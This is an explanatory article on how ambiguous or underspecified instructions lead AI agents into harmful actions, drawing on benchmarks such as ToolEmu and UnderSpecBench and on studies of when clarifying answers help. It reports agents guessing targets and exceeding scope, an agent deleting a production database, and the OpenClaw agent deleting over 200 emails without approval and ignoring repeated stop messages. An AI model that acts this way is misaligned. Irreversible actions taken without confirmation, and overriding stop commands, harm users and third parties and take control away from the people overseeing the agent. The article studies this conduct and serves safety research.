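# Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Underspecification as a Safety Problem for AI Agents

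## What it means for a task to be unclear

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to carry out a task for a user. People rarely tell an agent everything the task depends on, so it has to act, ask or stop with incomplete information. Suppose an engineer types "clean up the old database volume". A volume is a block of storage that a server attaches like a disk, and the company has two database volumes that are years old. One holds the staging copy of the database, where engineers rehearse changes, and the other holds the production copy, which contains the customers' records. The engineer means the staging copy and doesn't notice that the instruction could refer to either volume.

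The agent then works in a loop, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to a service. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the turn ends. The harness also supplies the model's context and determines whether the model can reach the engineer. A trajectory is one full attempt at a task, with every action and result in order. Here it might be very short: the agent lists the volumes, sees two candidates, deletes one and reports success.

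Picking the staging volume would do little harm, but if the agent picks the other, the company loses its customers' records. The two commands differ by a single name, yet they differ greatly in blast radius, which is how far the effects spread and how hard they are to undo. A similar incident reportedly happened at PocketOS in 2026, when an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database and its backups.

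### Facts, wording and the wanted action

Several things are unsettled in the engineer's request, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether a running service still reads from the staging volume or when someone last took a backup. The answers don't depend on what the engineer meant, and the agent can often find them with a read-only command.

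An instruction is ambiguous when its wording allows two or more reasonable readings. For example, "old" might mean created long ago or replaced by something newer.

Underspecification is broader than ambiguity. An instruction is underspecified when it and its context together do not settle which course of action the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself and underspecification as a property of the relation between a request and its setting, so the same words can be underspecified in one setting and adequate in another. If the server had only one volume, "old" would be just as loose a word, but there would be no doubt about which volume to clean. "Delete volume db-7" has only one reading, but it is still underspecified if it matters whether the agent saves a copy first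 and the context doesn't settle that.

Two examples from She and colleagues show the difference between an unclear task and an agent's error. In one, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent takes this as permission to pay what is overdue. The task was unclear because "handle" could have meant paying, rejecting or reporting back. In the other, a user tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30. This was an error, since the instruction was complete and the agent had no need to ask a clarifying question.

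*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" more strictly, for requests that an agent cannot fulfil at all without the missing information. For safety, the wider sense seems better, because a gap that often does no harm is harder to notice than one that always stops the work. An agent that picks between two volumes at random, for example, will be right half the time.

### Four kinds of gap

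Pu and colleagues also sort gaps by what is missing, using four categories they drew from examples rather than from a theory of language. They went through 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark in which agents do office work in a simulated software firm, and looked for the kinds of missing information that made agents fail or diverge.

| Gap | What is open | An everyday case | In the volume request |
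|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, and what counts as done | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | Does "clean up" mean delete, archive or shrink? |
| Constraint | Which rules, limits or thresholds apply | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? | Must a backup exist first? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Which one, and where is it? | Staging or production? |
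| Context | What background the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." Which team, and by email or chat? | What do people at this company call "old"? |

These categories overlap. "Old" could be a constraint (an age limit in days) or a piece of house usage, and 33 tasks from one simulated office are too few to show that any list is complete. Sorting the gaps is still useful because it hints at where the answer might be. An agent can often close an input gap by looking around the system, whereas a goal gap usually sends it back to the person who wrote the request. The kind of gap does not show how much harm a wrong guess would do, though. A request can leave out the length of a summary or the identity of a storage volume, but only a wrong guess about the volume can destroy a company's records.

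### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently, into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something, such as whether a backup of the volume exists, and learning more removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise and remains however much one learns. Whether a disk will fail during the next copy is, for practical purposes, aleatoric.

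Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division is poorly suited to agents. They first say that researchers disagree on what the terms mean, even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and after training it considers only two hypotheses possible, always or never. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree have to call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses have to call it close to zero. Researchers also disagree about "aleatoric" uncertainty. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data is collected. Some authors call that error irreducible, while others say it can be reduced by using a different model.

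The more serious problem arises when the agent can ask the user. Just after the engineer types the request, the uncertainty about which volume they meant looks aleatoric, because no amount of studying those six words will resolve it. But it also looks epistemic, because the agent could ask and the reply would resolve it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded in 2009, writing about engineering models, that the two labels reflect which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce, and that no further fact determines which is which. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt this conclusion.

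They then write the doubt about the task as a quantity of its own:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt

Here x is the conversation so far, t ranges over the tasks the user might have in mind, and y is the model's next output. For the volume request, t has two values, so the integral becomes a sum of two terms. Suppose the context makes staging 80% likely. Even if the agent knows exactly how to delete either volume, so that P(y | t) contains no uncertainty, acting on the more likely reading still carries a 20% risk of destroying the wrong data. Teaching the model more about databases improves P(y | t) but does little for P(t | x). This is why Kirchhof and colleagues say that training a model on more knowledge won't remove this kind of uncertainty, which arises during use because the user has supplied too little information. They also include uncertainty from missing details, as when someone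 asks for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without naming a country. Min and colleagues found in 2020 that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries had ambiguities of this sort.

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the old terms still help in training, for example in choosing which examples to learn from next, and that a plain probability is easier for another program to use than a paragraph of explanation. But an agent can't rely on these terms to determine whether it can get more information, because that depends on the harness and on when the agent runs. If an engineer is at the keyboard, the agent can settle which volume to delete by asking one question. In an unattended run at three in the morning, the same doubt may remain unless somebody labelled the volumes. Asking also sometimes fails because, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, the user may not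 know the missing detail either.

### How unclear instructions became a safety concern

Concern about unclear tasks predates language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses accidents, in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In one example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room holds too many other breakable things to list. An objective that covers only the box gives the robot no reason to avoid damaging them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also expected the problem to grow with autonomy, because a system that only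 makes recommendations has limited means of doing damage, while people cannot always correct one that acts directly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising change itself. The simplest version penalises the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state, but a system trained this way would resist all change, including changes that other people make. Even a refined version would solve only part of the engineer's problem, because the job is to delete a volume. A penalty on disruption might protect neighbouring systems and favour deleting the volume that fewer things depend on, but it wouldn't tell the system which volume the engineer meant. Not knowing whether the engineer meant staging or production is an input gap, whereas the vase example is a constraint gap.

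The word "underspecification" entered machine learning with a different meaning from the one used here. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies it to training pipelines. A pipeline is underspecified in this sense when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in use. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed then determines which one it returns. In both senses, there are too few constraints to single out one solution. But the paper is about which model training produces, where no user can say which predictor was intended, and its remedy is to test models for the behaviour one needs.

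Ruan and colleagues brought the concern to language-model agents in 2023 with ToolEmu, a test bed in which one language model simulates the tools that another uses. Its instructions are harmless but incomplete. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 36 toolkits across 144 test cases, and a run took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) explains that each test case comes with notes on what the instruction leaves out and what could go wrong, which the simulator uses to set up a situation where a careless assumption does damage. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to give Alice Smith delivery access to a home and may let the wrong person in if it acts on unclear information.

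*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even the safest agent Ruan and colleagues tested in ToolEmu failed in potentially severe ways in 23.9% of cases, often because it acted on an unwarranted assumption instead of asking. Human annotators confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified. If the same share held for the safest agent, its rate would drop to about 16%. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, because the test cases have gaps by design and the simulator pushes towards failure. The behaviour persisted in newer models. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the same 144 cases on 12 of them, with a different model as judge. On a safety scale from 0 to 3, under the standard prompt, GPT-5 averaged 1.78, Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 1.01, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with 0.27.

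The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) has a section on how natural language underspecifies goals. Users tend to leave out what should not change, which philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem. The survey's open questions include how to make agents more robust to underspecification, and more conservative when they are uncertain or about to do something with large effects. It also cites D'Amour and colleagues here, which shows how easily the two senses of underspecification are conflated. The problem was still open in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns of systems that optimise for the literal specification at the expense of what the user intended. It suggests assistance games, a framework in which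 the system has to infer the user's goal under uncertainty, as one way forward. It adds that nobody has settled what the "true goal" is when a person's preferences are incomplete, as the engineer's would be if they had no view about backups until someone asked.

### A safety requirement or a useful feature

Much safety work assumes that someone means harm, whether a user who wants help with a crime or a model that pursues its own aims. She and her colleagues instead study agents that, without malice, act on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption. In the volume case, everyone means well. A filter for dangerous requests wouldn't block the engineer's request, because it is ordinary and the engineer has every right to make it. Training the model to be more helpful may not prevent the mistake, because deleting something promptly seems helpful given the task.

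More capable models will guess better on some unclear requests, because whether a request is underspecified depends on its context, and a more capable agent can read more of that context, such as labels, timestamps and old tickets. But an agent can learn from a timestamp only that nobody has written to a volume for a year, not whether the engineer wants it deleted. If that decision isn't recorded anywhere the agent can look, a better model has no more evidence of it than a worse one.

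Whether handling unclear tasks is a safety problem or just a useful feature depends on who a wrong guess harms and whether the harm can be undone. An agent that asks how long a summary should be saves its user a rewrite, and a developer can reasonably weigh that benefit against speed, averaged over many users. Such averages are little help when an agent might delete a storage volume that holds a production database. A hundred correct clean-ups would not restore the database, and the people whose records were in it would never have seen the instruction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* points out that safety tests for agents, including ToolEmu, generally consider harm to the user who gave the instruction and leave out harm to such third parties.

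## Why gaps in instructions cost more on longer tasks

The request about the old database volume would take an agent only a few steps. Agents can now finish many much longer tasks, and people leave more unsaid when they hand over a long task. An early mistake in a long task can also affect more of the later steps.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known record of how long these tasks have become. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes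 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The recent estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. According to Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 at about sixteen hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended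 ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker where the work needed judgment.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster on the tasks they complete. More importantly, METR designs its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified", so the horizon shows how agents perform after somebody has already filled the gaps. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing", whereas a single mistake such as deleting the wrong volume can have severe consequences. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal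 data that agents' horizons on real research work are much shorter and have grown more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, and unclear instructions would be only part of that.

### More choices left to the agent

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to move the whole staging system to a new server. The request doesn't say whether scheduled jobs should start running there at once, which user accounts to keep, or what to do with five years of logs. If the agent guesses each such choice right with probability q, and the guesses are independent, the chance that it gets all k of them right is

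P(all k right) = q^k

At q = 0.95, the chance of getting every choice right is about 60% for ten choices and 8% for fifty. It drops below 50% at the fourteenth choice. To have a 90% chance of getting all fifty right, the agent would need to be right about 99.8% of the time on each. An agent can therefore seem very good at guessing what people want on short tasks and still get something wrong on almost every long one.

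Independence is a strong assumption, though, because one belief about the user often determines several choices. For example, an agent that correctly works out that the move is a rehearsal for moving production can infer most of the details from that. If the guesses were either all right or all wrong, the chance of getting everything right would stay at 0.95 however many there were. With no assumption about how the guesses are related, the chance can lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95 for ten choices, and anywhere between 0 and 0.95 for fifty.

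Correlation doesn't change the average number of wrong guesses, which stays at 2.5 out of fifty, but it concentrates them in fewer runs. More runs are then entirely right, while the bad runs are worse. An agent that has misunderstood the purpose of the move will make many wrong choices that are consistent with each other, so nothing in its own work will look out of place.

Agents' failures seem to cluster in this way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length were a chain of equally hard, independent steps, the agent should have had similar odds of success on all of them. The tasks were well specified, so the figures reflect errors in general. But wrong guesses about what a user wants probably cluster too, because a detail missing from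 the instruction is missing on every attempt.

The formula also assumes that every wrong guess spoils the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 requests with information removed. The missing information caused failure in 37 of them and led to a valid result that the user hadn't intended in 28. In the other 19, agents succeeded anyway. So k should count only the choices that matter and that the agent won't notice and repair. It also needn't grow in proportion to the length of the task. For example, an agent renaming ten thousand files by the same rule may take a long time but has only one rule to guess.

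### Later steps build on early guesses

The formula treats all guesses alike, but an early guess usually affects more of the work than a late one. If the agent copies the wrong volume at the start of the move, its later work converting the data, setting up accounts and connecting services will depend on that volume, even if it makes no further mistakes.

Gulati and colleagues describe this with a simple model. One piece of information is missing, and d is its type: goal, constraint, input or context. The value of information, VOI_d(t), is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the agent gets the answer after t actions. The commitment, C_d(t), is the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information, from 0 to 1. They then propose a bound:

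VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0)(1 − C_d(t))

A late answer can raise the chance of success by at most as much as it would have at the start, reduced in proportion to the share of the work so far that depends on a guess. Suppose a complete instruction would have raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. If three quarters of the actions so far depend on a guess, the answer can now add at most 0.10.

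The model predicts that information about goals and context will lose value quickly, since it affects nearly everything the agent does. Information about inputs should lose value more steadily, because only some steps use the data and the agent can partly work out which data to use by exploring. The pattern for constraints is harder to predict, since an agent may not notice a rule until it has broken it, and changing finished work to fit a new rule can itself cause damage.

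Gulati and colleagues assume that the agent can't undo its actions, and the bound holds only if that is true. Many actions are easy to undo. C_d(t) is a share of the actions so far, so it equals 1 if the agent has taken only one action and that action depends on the gap. Under the bound, the answer is then worthless, even if the agent could redo the action in a second. The model therefore fits actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a volume, much better than ones that are easy to redo, such as saving a file in the wrong format.

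### What a late answer is worth

In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues reported how much an answer helps when it arrives at different times, though they did not measure commitment directly. They used 84 requests from the set that Pu and colleagues had built to show that agents fail more often when details are missing. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that use real software tools and take 6 to 20 actions. Another 30 came from TheAgentCompany, the simulated office, and took 6 to 49 actions. The other 18 came from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real code, and took 1 to 121 actions.

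They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. They first measured how many actions each model took with the complete instruction. Then they gave the model the incomplete request and inserted a message from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, they also ran each task with the complete instruction and with the incomplete request but no answer. With three attempts per condition, this came to 6,048 runs. The agents had no way to ask questions, so the experiment measured how much an answer helps but not whether an agent would have asked for it.

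The scores below are pass@3, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task paired with one model.

| Benchmark and gap | Cases | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
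| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
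| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The effect was clearest on MCP-Atlas when information about the goal was missing. An answer that came 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as a complete instruction, but by 70% it was no better than no answer. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning a CSV file. Without further information, the models produced JSON, a format that programmers use. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. Answers about missing inputs helped less to begin with, and their benefit declined more gradually.

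The abstract makes a stronger claim, that answering any type of question past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never answering. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Constraint information provided 90% of the way through still led to a score of 0.68, against 0.56 with no answer, and scores for the other three gaps were also above their baselines at that point. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that late constraint information still helped. The result that best fits the abstract is for input information on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.25 at 90% and 0.33 with no answer, but the difference is about two cases in 28.

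Other results also rest on very few cases. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for goals on MCP-Atlas means that the models solved 9 of 18 cases instead of 14. In one SWE-Bench Pro row, agents that got no answer did better than agents with the complete instruction, which can only be noise. After a correction for multiple comparisons, a late answer was significantly better than none only for goal and constraint gaps that caused failure, and only up to 30% of the way through. Constraint gaps on MCP-Atlas provide no evidence about timing, since the models scored 0.12 both with the complete instruction and with no answer.

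The study is also difficult to apply to long tasks because the value of answers fell most steeply on MCP-Atlas, which has the shortest tasks. On a task of 6 to 20 actions, the 10% point comes after one or two actions, and the 30% point after six at most. On SWE-Bench Pro, where some tasks are much longer, late answers kept more of their value. That may be partly an artefact, because some of its tasks needed only one action. On those tasks, the messages labelled 10% and 90% arrived at the same moment, which makes the curve look flatter.

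The amount of discarded work is better evidence that late answers are harmful on long tasks. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions an agent took before the answer that it did not take when it had the complete instruction. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 such actions with an early answer to 10.4 with a late one. On TheAgentCompany, their share of all actions before the answer rose from 0% to 21.7%. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

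Gulati and colleagues, who all work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, also argue that the timing effects depend on the tasks rather than the models, because the models' scores were strongly correlated on TheAgentCompany. But agents failed most of those tasks even with complete instructions, so the correlation may largely mean that all the models found the same tasks impossible. METR has since added several models to its chart that are stronger than those in the study. A replication with newer models and more tasks would be more useful than further analysis of these runs.

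### When models ask without waiting for an answer

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for asking the user questions. Each model had 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

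The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the models were told in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it. This makes Gemini's failure to ask more striking, and the other two models might have asked less often without that prompt.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that models ask about goals too late, but their experiment doesn't show that earlier questions would have helped. The sessions used TheAgentCompany, where answers about goals made no clear difference at any time. On MCP-Atlas, by contrast, an answer about the goal that arrived around 43% or 50% of the way through would have lost most of its value. Claude also asked later and less often than GPT-5.2, yet succeeded in 11% of its sessions compared with GPT-5.2's 3%. Claude may have chosen better questions, or it may have been better at the tasks.

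### Instructions that lose their hold

So far the missing information has been something that the user hadn't yet said. Agents can also go wrong on information they have received.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. The first piece stated the general aim, and each later one added a detail. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn to the model being tested. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, on tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

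Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with an average drop of 39%. The paper's introduction gives a smaller drop, from 90% to 65%, but the results by task support the larger figure. When the models got all the pieces together in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi then measured separately how well a model can do and how much its results vary. They ran each instruction ten times and called the 90th-percentile score the model's aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were 50 points apart. Such a model might well pass one trial with an unclear instruction and fail the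 next.

They trace much of the problem to early answers. A model would often offer a full solution before it had all the details, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then keep parts of that solution when the missing details arrived. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had asked for.

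Repeating the instructions helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when it came in pieces. Restating everything so far at each turn raised the score to 65.3, and one full restatement at the end raised it to 76.6. That last message contained every requirement, but the model still did much worse than when it had made no earlier attempts.

Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once, because the new sentences did not affect the earlier translations. The drop in performance on other tasks therefore seems to come from new information that changes work already done, as the commitment model predicts, rather than from the number of turns.

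These models date from early 2025 or before, and the user was simulated. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user always supplied every detail in the end. That isn't certain, since a real user would often object to a wrong answer, while the simulated one went on to the next detail. The newer models in the timing study made good use of late answers on SWE-Bench Pro, so getting stuck on an early guess may be avoidable.

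In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a person's own accounts, lost an instruction from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using it to sort her email and had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent did well for weeks on a small test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails after she connected it to her real one.

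In an explanation that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a trajectory grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue said the summary left out the rule about waiting for approval. Her instruction had been complete and clear when she gave it, but it developed a constraint gap partway through the task because the rule was no longer in the text available to the model.

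That explanation rests on Yue's account, and it doesn't cover everything that happened. Her messages show that at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. she told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her messages were new, so a summary of older text doesn't readily explain why the agent didn't obey them.

Still, the incident shows why a short trial can mislead. The harness did not have to summarise anything on the small inbox, so weeks of good behaviour did not show whether the rule would survive a summary. To find out in advance, Yue would have had to test on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. A block on deletion in the harness, which only she could lift, would not have depended on the rule staying in the model's context.

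### What an agent can find out along the way

A good argument against much of this is that a longer task also gives an agent more chances to discover what the user left unsaid. During the server move, it might read a configuration file that lists which accounts are still in use, or find an old ticket that explains what the logs are for. An agent with a three-step task may never see either.

Looking up missing details can greatly improve an agent's chance of getting every choice right, but that chance can still be low on long tasks. Suppose an agent guesses right 80% of the time but can look up the answers to three quarters of its open choices. It is then right on 95% of them. Over ten independent choices, its chance of getting everything right rises from about 11% to 60%. Over fifty, it rises from almost zero to only 8%.

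Agents can find some of the missing information themselves. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user asked for information from a customer database without naming the table. Gulati and colleagues report that agents listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found the right table. But exploration didn't make up for the whole loss. On input gaps, agents given no answer scored 0.33 on MCP-Atlas and 0.63 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.57 and 0.83 for agents with complete instructions.

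Goal gaps caused nearly the same loss on SWE-Bench Pro (0.37) as on MCP-Atlas (0.40), although SWE-Bench Pro tasks are longer. This suggests that longer tasks don't generally let agents recover missing information, but it also gives no sign that a single gap causes a larger loss on a longer task. The comparison is weak evidence either way because the benchmarks also differ in subject and scoring.

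Laban and Hayashi came closer to testing this directly. They split each of 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight, so that the conversation grew longer while the task stayed the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two pieces, and more pieces made little further difference. So the argument that gaps do more harm on longer tasks rests mainly on those tasks having more gaps and more work that depends on them. There is little evidence that length alone makes each gap worse.

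An agent also has to discover missing information before it takes an action that depends on it. A long task is an advantage when the agent can look for a backup or read old tickets before it changes anything. But if it deletes a volume at step 3 and at step 40 finds a ticket with instructions to keep it, it is too late to prevent the mistake.

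## What agents do when the target, scope or limits are left open

When an instruction is incomplete, an agent can look for the missing information, ask, stop or guess. Researchers have measured how often agents guess when an instruction does not specify which object to change, how far a change may go, or which rules apply. Guessing is common in all three cases, though some of the highest failure rates partly reflect test design.

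### When several objects fit the description

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, includes requests much like the one about the old database volume. It covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, in which people routinely delete stale branches, roll back releases and silence alerts. Each of its 69 task families draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks that involve destroying data, for example, are based on the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

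For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and then varied its wording. They used four levels of clarity for the intended action and four for the target, which ranged from a full, unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates. They also described the operation as taking place either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour must come from the wording.

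The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had done the intended thing to the intended object, touched a wrong object, or exceeded the scope of the task, for instance by using a broader command than necessary. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what was intended and nothing more.

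In the results below, the action rate is a share of all runs. The other three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| What the wording varied | Action rate | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
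| Blast radius, from small to large | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Much of the fall in safe success from 67.9% to 8.6% comes from the test's design. When several objects fit the description and only one counts as correct, no agent can be reliably right by acting. It is more telling that agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest targets. In the logs, they inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and went ahead without checking which one the user meant. Even the most cautious combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, acted in 36.4% of these runs, while DeepSeek-v4 acted in 81.3%.

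Vague descriptions of the action did less damage than vague targets. If an instruction names one branch, an agent can often infer from context what the user wants done to it. But even when the instruction fully named the target, agents overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted. Some of those instructions were vague about the action, so this is not the rate for clear requests.

Agents violated at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. The abstract incorrectly gives the range as 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages apply only to runs in which the agent acted.

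Whether one agent looks safer than another also depends on the denominator. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in only 48%, so DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all runs and Haiku in 27.0%. DeepSeek-v4 also had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of runs against Haiku's 21.4%. Although it overstepped most often, a benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first.

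Most of the difference comes from how readily each model asks questions. Haiku asked a question in 38 to 45% of its runs, depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew.

### When a mistake would spread

Agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the operation on a shared or production system (64.0%) as on a contained one (65.5%). Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to what is missing from an instruction rather than to how much damage a command could do.

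Averaging over clear and vague requests could hide some of the agents' caution. A large blast radius is not in itself a reason to refuse when the user has named the object and asked for the action, so a careful agent should hold back more when the target is vague *and* the stakes are high. But only a quarter of the prompts name the target fully, so a strong reaction to the stakes in the rest would have visibly lowered the average. A better reason for doubt is that the danger existed only in the wording, and an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way.

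The kind of system an agent was changing mattered far more. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks that organise work, such as closing issues, and in 37.6% on tasks that change a project's software dependencies. On deployment and traffic tasks, they exceeded it in 59.8% of runs, and the safe success rate was only 16.6%. On infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, they exceeded it in 77.2%, and the safe success rate was only 12.6%.

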